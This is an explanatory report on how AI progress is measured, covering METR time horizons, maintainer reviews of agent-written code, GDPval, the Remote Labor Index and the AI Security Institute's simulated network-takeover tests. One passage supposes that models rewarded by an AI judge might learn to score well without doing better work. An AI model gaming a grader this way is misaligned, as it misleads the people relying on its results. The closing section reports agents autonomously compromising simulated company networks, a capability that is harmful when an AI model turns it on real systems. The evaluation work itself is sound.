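The maintainers' advantage was context, the knowledge that experienced employees have but that the instructions leave out and most outside experts would lack. For example, experienced employees remember past bugs and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer under five minutes, but the agents failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. Contractors had to ask what some of the tools were, while the agents knew the tools but struggled with the size of a real codebase.

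Context isn't one of the 16 messiness features, so even a perfect analysis of messiness would miss this part of the gap between METR's tasks and a job. The blog post *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR should have drawn a bolder conclusion from its own experiment. METR tries to limit the problem by writing tasks that need little context. But most software work needs a lot of it, so according to the post, METR should test agents on high-context tasks against people who know the project. This is a good argument if the question is when AI could replace an employee. But for a company choosing between an agent and a contractor, the contractor's time is the better comparison.

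Witkin also argues that the trend would be shallower if it were measured in experts' time, because experts probably save a larger share of the time on long tasks than on very short ones.

The internal issues give a rough idea of how much shallower the trend would be. The time horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes). If experts were no faster on the shortest tasks and five to 18 times faster on the longest, there would be 2.3 to 4.2 fewer doublings, and the long-run doubling time would be 25% to 55% longer. This probably overstates the slowdown, because METR designed its suite to need less context than its own coding issues do. Even a 55% increase would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 11 months, and growth would still be exponential.

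The adjustment could be smaller for recent models, whose horizons are all in hours, depending on whether experts' advantage keeps growing on longer tasks. That advantage might shrink instead, because a newcomer who spends a month on a project learns much of what the experts know.

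## Work that no automatic test can grade

The tasks in METR's original suite and in SWE-bench Verified are verifiable, meaning that a program can check success quickly and cheaply. Much of an employee's work can't be checked this way. For example, no program can reliably check whether a report addresses the right question or whether colleagues will be able to maintain a piece of code. If AI is improving fastest on verifiable tasks, the slope of METR's chart is too steep for other kinds of work, even if METR measured it carefully.

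### The verifiability argument

The argument that verifiability biases the charts has four premises:

1. Researchers who build benchmarks prefer verifiable tasks, because automatic tests run quickly, need no human graders and work again on every new model.
2. AI companies can use the same kind of test as the reward in reinforcement learning, and such training has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.
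3. What models learn this way carries over only partly to work that no program can grade.
4. A large part of real work is of that kind.

If all four are true, models improve fastest on the tasks that researchers can measure most easily. Few people dispute that benchmarks favour verifiable tasks or that companies train on them. According to Newsroom America, it is an open question how much of the progress carries over to other tasks.

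If each doubling of time horizons on verifiable tasks brings a full doubling on other work, the charts get only the level wrong for that other work. If it brings less, they get the slope wrong too. Agents would do worse on unverifiable work today in either case, so we can't tell which is true from today's gap alone.

The bias may be largest for long tasks. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on LessWrong, argues that METR's HCAST tasks include too little "fuzzy" (hard to evaluate) work and so might overstate what agents can do over long periods. This is plausible because a month of work usually involves more decisions that nobody can check at the time than an hour of work does.

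The usual reply is that many skills, such as noticing a failed action and trying something else, are just as useful on a job with no tests. Companies may also be able to grade work without a program. METR's *Research Update* (2025) raises the possibility of using another AI model as the judge, and says that if this works well, the weakness on unverifiable work is less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

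Research hasn't settled what makes agents strong on some tasks and weak on others. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several explanations on transcripts of agents doing METR's tasks and found little or no support for any of them. The paper attributes this mostly to its method and data. METR's tasks are also poorly suited to detecting an effect of verifiability, because nearly all of them are verifiable.

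### Two ways of grading the same code

A better test is to grade the same work twice, once by a program and once by a person. METR did this in August 2025 with 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. One issue was a request for a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji or an accented letter that the computer stores as several characters.

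The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a basic scaffold. For algorithmic scoring, METR ran tests the agent never saw, which the maintainers had written for their own solutions. For holistic scoring, METR staff read 15 of the agent's solutions and judged whether the project could accept them without substantial extra work.

The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. None of the 15 solutions that METR read was usable as it stood, although four of them had passed all the tests. METR recorded five kinds of defect:

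| Defect | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems, such as brittle or long-winded code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Every solution had at least three of these defects. Defects other than faults in the core function were about as common in the solutions that passed as in those that failed, though four solutions are too few to conclude much from.

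The issues were about as hard for the agent as their length would suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and the logistic curve with β = 0.6 predicts 44% success on a task of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% that METR measured. The horizon therefore predicted well whether the code would pass tests, but very poorly whether a maintainer could use it.

Saying that none of the solutions were usable also makes the agent seem less helpful than it was. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the average issue from scratch. The 26-minute figure is based on rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code.

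Both projects also have very strict standards for documentation and testing, which a small company's internal tools might not need. In the forum discussion *METR Research Update*, one commenter took the result as a reason to rely less on the time-horizon trend in forecasts. Another warned against taking the exact numbers seriously, and someone asked for the experiment to be repeated with a newer model such as GPT-5.

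### The maintainer review study

METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, in March 2026. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 issues. The models included GPT-5. The oldest was the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025.

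The reviewers had to accept each change or ask for improvements, as they would in their normal work. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. It told them the changes had passed automatic tests and asked them to overlook any missing tests, which made the review slightly easier for the agents to pass.

Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

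Even after this correction, the maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than when graded by tests (standard error 2.7). The gap appeared in all three projects, and it remained when METR counted as successes any changes that the maintainer thought were more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

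Some of the rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the change passed the tests but broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

Reviewers accepted a much higher proportion than in 2025, when METR found no usable solutions. Newer models can't be the whole reason, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in both studies. The tasks in the first study were much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the second. A longer change has more places for a serious flaw, and one is enough for a rejection. The first study was also very small. Even if half of all test-passing solutions had been usable, a random sample of four would have included no usable ones about 6% of the time.

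METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments from a reviewer and try again, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But the result does show that anyone who took a SWE-bench score of 60% to mean "solves 60% of real issues" would have badly overestimated the agents of 2024 and 2025.

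### Whether newer models narrowed the gap

Newer models scored higher with the maintainers, but their test scores rose more. The gap between the two scores widened by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), which is not quite significant at the 5% level. METR calls this weak evidence that progress is slower by the maintainers' standard.

The estimate depends heavily on one model, GPT-5, whose code the maintainers judged much worse than that of Anthropic's models. When METR kept only models that had been state of the art on release, which excluded GPT-5, the estimated widening of the gap fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap also grew by 21 points a year in Sphinx but appeared to shrink by 12 in scikit-learn, though the scikit-learn figure is very noisy.

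The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers can widen in percentage points even if newer models' test-passing code is no worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues (32%) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63 (66%). If maintainers accepted half of each model's passing changes, the gap would have grown from 16 points to 33 in 15 months, or about 14 points a year. METR measured growth of only 9.6 points a year, so its data are consistent with maintainers accepting the same share of every model's passing changes, or a slowly rising share.

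A constant share would still mean slower growth in time horizons. The logistic curve gives the number of horizon doublings that each rise in success requires, taking β = 0.6 for both ways of grading:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Doublings in 15 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | 32% | 66% | 2.4 | 6 months |
| Maintainers, if they accept half | 16% | 33% | 1.6 | 9 months |

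Progress would be about a third slower by the maintainers' standard, and still exponential, but this is only an illustration, since nobody has measured β for maintainers' decisions. By the same figures, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in September 2025 would be doing about as well with maintainers as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done on the tests in June 2024, a delay of roughly 15 months. Finding out whether that delay is growing would require the same comparison for later models.

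The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing changes failed to do what the issue asked. Claude 4 Opus had fewer outright failures and more changes whose only fault was poor quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality. This is some evidence for the transfer reply, or at least that companies can improve the qualities tests miss when they try to. GPT-5 came out less than two months before Claude 4.5 Sonnet and passed nearly as many tests, so its poorer code quality probably reflects how OpenAI trained it more than any general limit at the time.

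All five models are now more than a year old, and METR says newer ones might give different results. The study is much better evidence of a gap in 2025 than of the gap's size today.

### Philosophical arguments

Tests can check at least part of a piece of code, but some questions have no answer key and no agreed method for finding one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is meant to test models on such questions by grading criticisms of arguments rather than grading conclusions. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree that a particular objection to it is weak.

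The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central the attacked point is, how successfully the critique attacks it and how good the critique is overall. A model gets the same text and critique and must predict the experts' ratings.

One text tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is a mistake because that premise only describes what somebody believes. Two of the three experts gave the critique 0 overall and the third gave it 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. A better critique locates the moral claim in the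 second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

To compare models, Cooper and colleagues take pairs of critiques of the same text. If a model ranks a pair in the wrong order, it gets a penalty equal to the difference between the human scores. Lower averages are better:

| OpenAI model | Average penalty | Improvement on random ratings |
|---|---|---|
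| Random ratings | 0.173 | |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 0.158 | 9% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.152 | 12% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.146 | 16% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 0.122 | 29% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.094 | 46% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.080 | 54% |

The margins of error are about 0.02, so neighbouring models are often hard to tell apart. But the penalty roughly halved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so models were clearly getting better at a task for which no program can produce the right answer.

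It is less clear whether training on verifiable tasks was responsible. Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without "thinking", the long chains of reasoning that companies train mainly on mathematics and code. Thinking made little difference. With it switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that this training doesn't generalize to conceptual questions.

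That fits the verifiability argument, but the Claude comparison is between two settings of one model, and switching off long reasoning doesn't undo the changes reinforcement learning has already made to it. The results for OpenAI's models suggest more transfer. The penalty was 0.094 for o3, a reasoning model, and 0.127 for GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released the same week, but the two may differ in many other ways. Two pairs from the French company Mistral are closer to a fair test, since the reasoning model and the ordinary one are separate models. The reasoning models did better in both pairs, by 0.004 and 0.015, which is within the margin of error.

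A good score may also partly reflect recognition of writing style. A model could do fairly well by identifying who wrote each critique, because the researchers' own long critiques are nearly always strong and many of the AI-written ones are weak.

### METR's judgment tasks in November 2026

METR began using the dataset in its own evaluations. For a report published on September 1, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on it and on Sunlight, a task in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. These tests had a minor role, as METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. Three weeks later, METR (2026) reported on Claude Opus 5.5, and the dataset was one of only five tasks that METR ran itself.

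METR (2026) also limited its conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 to work that can be checked, calling the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". A main reason was the model's strong performance on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a target score as quickly as possible. This kind of AI research is especially easy to verify because the fastest entry to reach the target wins.

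The November update by Kinniment and colleagues reported results on tasks that need judgment, along with the new time horizons. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose tasks that matter for automating AI research, so the results provide little evidence about judgment in other fields, such as management or medicine.

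Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR still found none of the designs useful, so the bar is probably lower than usefulness. A design could be competent without being an evaluation that METR would want to run. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, so this is an inference.

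Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming UC Berkeley professor, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

The results partly support both camps. Sceptics can point out that agents with time horizons of a work week on METR's chart couldn't design one evaluation that METR's staff found useful. Boosters can reply that models went from clearly failing to borderline in a year, and that agents often go quickly from borderline to reliable. That has happened on many benchmarks, but most of those used verifiable tasks. Using them to predict progress on tasks that need judgment assumes that gains on the first kind of task carry over to the second, which is what the two camps dispute.

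### Estimating a growth rate

The evaluation-design results can't be used to calculate a doubling time. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are ordinal ratings, so a model that moved from one to the other might have improved enormously or started just below the threshold. The penalties on philosophical arguments are numbers, but they can't fall below zero or be converted into hours of human work, so the halving of the penalty between GPT-4 and GPT-5 can't be compared with a doubling time of four months.

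Measuring a growth rate comparable to METR's would require judgment tasks of many different lengths, the time humans take on each, and results from a series of models, all graded to the same standard. For TH1.1, METR tested 14 models on 228 tasks, with about six runs each, or about 19,000 runs in total. If a person needed half an hour to grade each run, the grading alone would take about 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work.

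Reviewers would also have to keep the same standard over time. METR notes that maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more of their code. If reviewers became more lenient, models would appear to improve faster than they did, and stricter reviewing would have the opposite effect. Researchers could check for this by mixing older solutions into each new batch, as METR did with human-written changes, but that adds more work.

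*Benchmarking real work* suggests an easier way to collect such tasks. Before starting a piece of real work, an engineer saves a copy of the code and a rough description of the goal. Afterwards, an AI model turns these into a full task with grading criteria for an AI judge. Because the engineer has just done the work, they can check the criteria, or grade an agent's attempt directly, much faster than a stranger could.

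AI judges would make grading affordable, but they have to agree with good human judges, and Claude Opus 4's verdict on Aunt Dahlia shows that a model can be confidently wrong. If an AI judge is accurate enough to measure progress on fuzzy work, companies can also use it as a reward in training. Models would then probably improve faster on that work, which would be real progress. But they might also learn to score better with the judge without doing better work, and the benchmark would again cover the tasks that are easiest to train on.

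It is also getting harder to measure how long tasks take people, even when the tasks are verifiable. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, another LessWrong post, reports that it wasn't possible to get human times for MirrorCode, a set of long software tasks, and that people are generally reluctant to do long tasks without AI. The post proposes measuring tasks by cost instead of time, adding the person's pay to the price of the AI they use. A task that takes an engineer 20 hours at $100 an hour, plus $400 of AI use, would count as a $2,400 task. People could then work as they normally do, and judgment tasks could go on the same scale as coding.

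But the cost of a task falls as AI improves. If better agents cut that engineer's time to five hours next year and the AI use still costs $400, the same task will cost $900. An agent that could do it in both years would seem to have got worse. Researchers could avoid this by fixing each task's cost at one year's prices and tools, but they would then need people to work with old models, which is only slightly easier than asking them to work without AI.

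## Realistic work outside software engineering

METR's chart and the maintainer reviews both concern software. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR looked for the same trend in other kinds of work by estimating time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The areas covered include mathematics contests, science questions, competitive programming, the use of ordinary computer programs and Tesla's self-driving software.

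### Estimating horizons from published scores

METR used published scores and rough estimates of how long the tasks take people for this study. It ran almost no new tests and hired nobody to do the tasks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Thomas Kwa worked through 28 problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming, Kwa assumed that easy, medium and hard problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on practice for job interviews.

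When a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR could fit its usual logistic curve and find both the horizon h and the steepness β. It also corrected for lucky guesses:

p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here c is the chance of guessing the answer, such as 0.25 for a question with four options.

Most developers publish only one overall percentage per benchmark, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and β. So METR assumed that β was 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. This works well for scores in the middle of a benchmark's range but badly for scores near the top. On a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of one hour whatever β is. A model that scores 90% has a horizon of 19 hours if β is 0.6, but only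 seven hours if β is 1.2.

METR ran into this problem on LiveCodeBench, where the true β is much higher than 0.6 and the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. On METR's own suite, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the original method's and always within a factor of two.

On mathematics, science questions and coding, models had time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. Doubling times varied much more across the full set of benchmarks, from about three months on mock versions of AIME, an American mathematics contest, to about 20 months for Tesla's software. METR found no benchmark on which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

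The study is good evidence that software isn't an exception, but it covers only a small part of the economy. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks leave out most of the skills those jobs require. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect AI to improve soon, which would make the trends in the study faster than is typical.

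### Computer use and driving

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a computer from images of the screen, using the mouse and keyboard. In March 2025, the best agents' horizons on this kind of work were about 50 times shorter than in other domains, or 5.6 doublings. Because horizons were growing at a similar rate in computer use and in those other domains, METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind.

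Agents often chose the right action but clicked in the wrong place. In a sample of 550 failures that OSWorld's developers examined, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking can't fully explain agents' short horizons, because their horizons were also short on WebArena, a test of using websites in which they can read the page's structure as text.

At the time, METR couldn't say whether domains with very short horizons would catch up or stagnate, but computer use has not stagnated. LLM Benchmark Watch's *OpenAI GPT-5.5 GA + agentic coding/math SOTA crushing Claude 4.7* lists a score of 78.7% on OSWorld for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, compared with 72% for people in the original OSWorld paper. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).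 GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Although its level of performance had been far behind, computer use turned out to lag by only a couple of years.

Driving is a better case for the sceptics. METR used reports of how far Tesla's software drives before a person has to take over, and converted the distances into minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is ln 2, or 0.69, times the average time between them. The horizon doubled only about 0.6 times a year. At that rate it would grow eightfold in five years, whereas with a four-month doubling time it would grow about 33,000-fold.

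Driving was also the only domain in the study that METR measured from real use instead of a benchmark. It has several of METR's messiness features, since the surroundings keep changing and some mistakes can't be undone. But the data cover only Tesla's software. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead but could not find suitable data on it. Tesla owners may also turn the software on only where they expect it to work well.

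The slower pace may also be because a car has to react at once, while much of the recent progress in language models has come from long chains of reasoning. A June 2026 study of time horizons without written-out reasoning found a much longer doubling time. If that result carries over to other systems, AI could be both worse at work that leaves no time for reasoning and slower to improve at it.

### Work on which length doesn't predict difficulty

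A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder, which isn't the case for questions about videos. On the benchmark Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this decline, METR calculated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes.

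The video results don't show that Gemini 1.5 Pro could do 17 hours of human work, because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments, and a person can skip to them. On another benchmark, METR compared success with the length of the relevant segments alone, and found little or no relationship there either.

METR dropped a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length of a task lowered the odds of success by less than about a fifth (β below 0.25). It also found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not predict whether o1 could do it. Work where task length barely predicts success has no doubling time in hours to compare with METR's chart, and researchers usually report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right.

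### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, editors and financial analysts. Each of the 1,320 tasks that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe in *GDPval* consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the professionals who wrote them average 14 years of experience.

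The published results cover 220 of these tasks. An expert in the occupation ranks two unlabelled deliverables, one from a person and one from a model. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so a model that scores 50% is slightly worse than the experts. If one comparison in ten were a tie, a model exactly as good as the experts would score 55%.

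In the first GDPval results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to CoinGeek, and the older GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Patwardhan and colleagues described the progress of OpenAI's models as roughly linear. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 84.9%, according to Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Is Here*. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra did not include a GDPval score.

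GDPval avoids the main weakness of automatic tests because experts judge the whole deliverable, including its layout and style. But its tasks are still much tidier than a real job. The prompt contains everything the model needs to know, and the model gets one attempt and doesn't have to talk to clients or colleagues. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because some models had recognizable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Some of the early gap also had little to do with professional skill. GPT-5 often lost because of formatting errors, and a prompt to check its files, together with a better scaffold, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

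In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation. Epoch AI later tried six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

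### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected complete projects from the freelance market. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in 23 fields, which took over 6,000 hours and cost clients more than $140,000. Professionals spent a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours on each project, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

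In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, plus realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the original paper, *Remote Labor Index*, reported that AI agents successfully completed at most 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* attributes that score to the agent Manus and gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported new results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

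AI performance on realistic work depends heavily on which work is tested. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on GDPval and 6% on the Remote Labor Index. Both use real professional work and human judges, but the Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, which often require video, audio or 3D models that agents have to produce with unfamiliar programs.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% also overstates the improvement in the models, because the Center changed the agents' setup. The agents now have a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticizes each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it, which the Center says improves the results. The Center also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Without scores for an older model in the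 same setup, it's unclear how much of the rise came from better models.

The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match the human verdicts on four older models, whose automation rates averaged 3.3%. The judge then gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, more than twice the human figure. The automation rate had risen about 2.5-fold from the older models' average by human evaluation, but nearly sixfold by the judge's scores. The judge ranked the models well, so it could be used to find the best one, but it would have greatly exaggerated the rate of progress.

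One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how this can happen. A client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and today's agents are weak at using such programs.

The Center knows how long every project took, so it also tried to calculate time horizons. It couldn't, because the models' success rates did not fall as human time rose. Agents fail at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The lack of a calculable horizon for this sample of freelance work is a problem for the idea that messy work simply has a shorter horizon on the same scale.

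### Testing whether a percentage grows exponentially

Time horizons don't work here, and the percentage itself can grow exponentially only while it is small. The best score on the Remote Labor Index grew by a factor of 6.3 in about eight months, which is 2.7 doublings, or one every three months. Another 2.7 doublings would take it to 100%, where it would have to stop growing however good AI became.

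Unlike success rates, odds have no ceiling. If p is the share of successes, the odds are p / (1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1, 80% is odds of 4 and 99% is odds of 99. If the odds grow exponentially, their natural logarithm, called the log-odds, rises in a straight line. Odds are also the natural way to compare these results with METR's chart, because in METR's logistic curve with β = 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by e^0.6, about 1.8.

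OpenAI's models on GDPval make a good worked example because their scores cover most of the range:

| Model | Release | Wins and ties | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13.7% | 0.16 | −1.84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | 0.63 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 5.62 | 1.73 |

The odds quadrupled in the first 15 months, doubling every seven and a half months. They then grew almost ninefold in eight months, doubling about every two and a half months. The April 2026 score was higher than the 52% predicted by a straight line through the first two percentages, so the linear trend of 2025 did not last. Measured by the odds, progress was faster than exponential, though three points are too few to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a jump. OpenAI may also have used different settings or graders for the later model.

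On the Remote Labor Index, the odds grew by a factor of 7.3 in those eight months. If they kept growing at that rate, the score would rise from 15.8% to 58% after eight more months, 91% after sixteen, and 99% after twenty-four. The last step would add only eight points, even though the odds would still be growing at the same rate.

If horizons on METR's tasks double every four months, the odds of success on a given task double every 4.6 months. The odds on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have recently doubled faster than that. This is evidence against the view that progress is slow on tasks graded by people, but it is weak, partly because benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models. If all the tasks on a benchmark are about equally hard, a slight improvement can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, which sharply raises the odds.

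The growth rate on the Remote Labor Index is also uncertain because the starting score was only six projects out of 240. If the projects were independent, the margin of error would allow the odds of success to have a doubling time anywhere from two to five months, even if the setup had not changed.

A fair test would keep the tasks, graders, agents' tools and budget the same for a long series of models, and rerun some old models whenever any of these changed. Researchers could then check whether a straight line in log-odds predicts new models' scores better than a bend or a curve, as Epoch AI did with other measures. They should ignore scores very close to 0% or 100%, where one or two tasks can double the odds. Disagreement between graders can also create a false ceiling. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time, so even a far better deliverable might lose some comparisons.

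Elo ratings, which come from chess, are another way to avoid the ceiling. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially growing odds. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a separate version of the benchmark that uses Elo ratings, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856. That ten-point gap gives the leader only a 51.4% chance of winning. Elo ratings can keep rising after models beat human experts nearly every time, but they then measure progress relative to other models, not people.

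Reporting results as odds can also make a gain in usefulness sound larger than it is. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures robot-control systems by their odds of beating an older system called π0. The best system's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. Both figures show an acceleration, but the second matters more to someone buying a robot. Playground, which offers to test developers' robot models, adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

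An average score could also rise because a few kinds of task went from impossible to easy while the rest stayed the same. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for this pattern in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. They found little evidence of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks and mostly saw continuous improvement across many tasks. But they included only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, which excludes much of the work that agents fail at on the Remote Labor Index.

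### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated company networks to measure whether an agent can take one over from start to finish without human help. The tests require planning over many steps, and the hardest network is closer to a real target than the self-contained security puzzles in most benchmarks.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the model. On December 1, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on its hardest network so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number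 of runs.

| Reported | Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
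| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and the institute did not deliberately leave a way in. Reliable success on Zero Energy came about eight months after the first success on the weakly defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run lasted five hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

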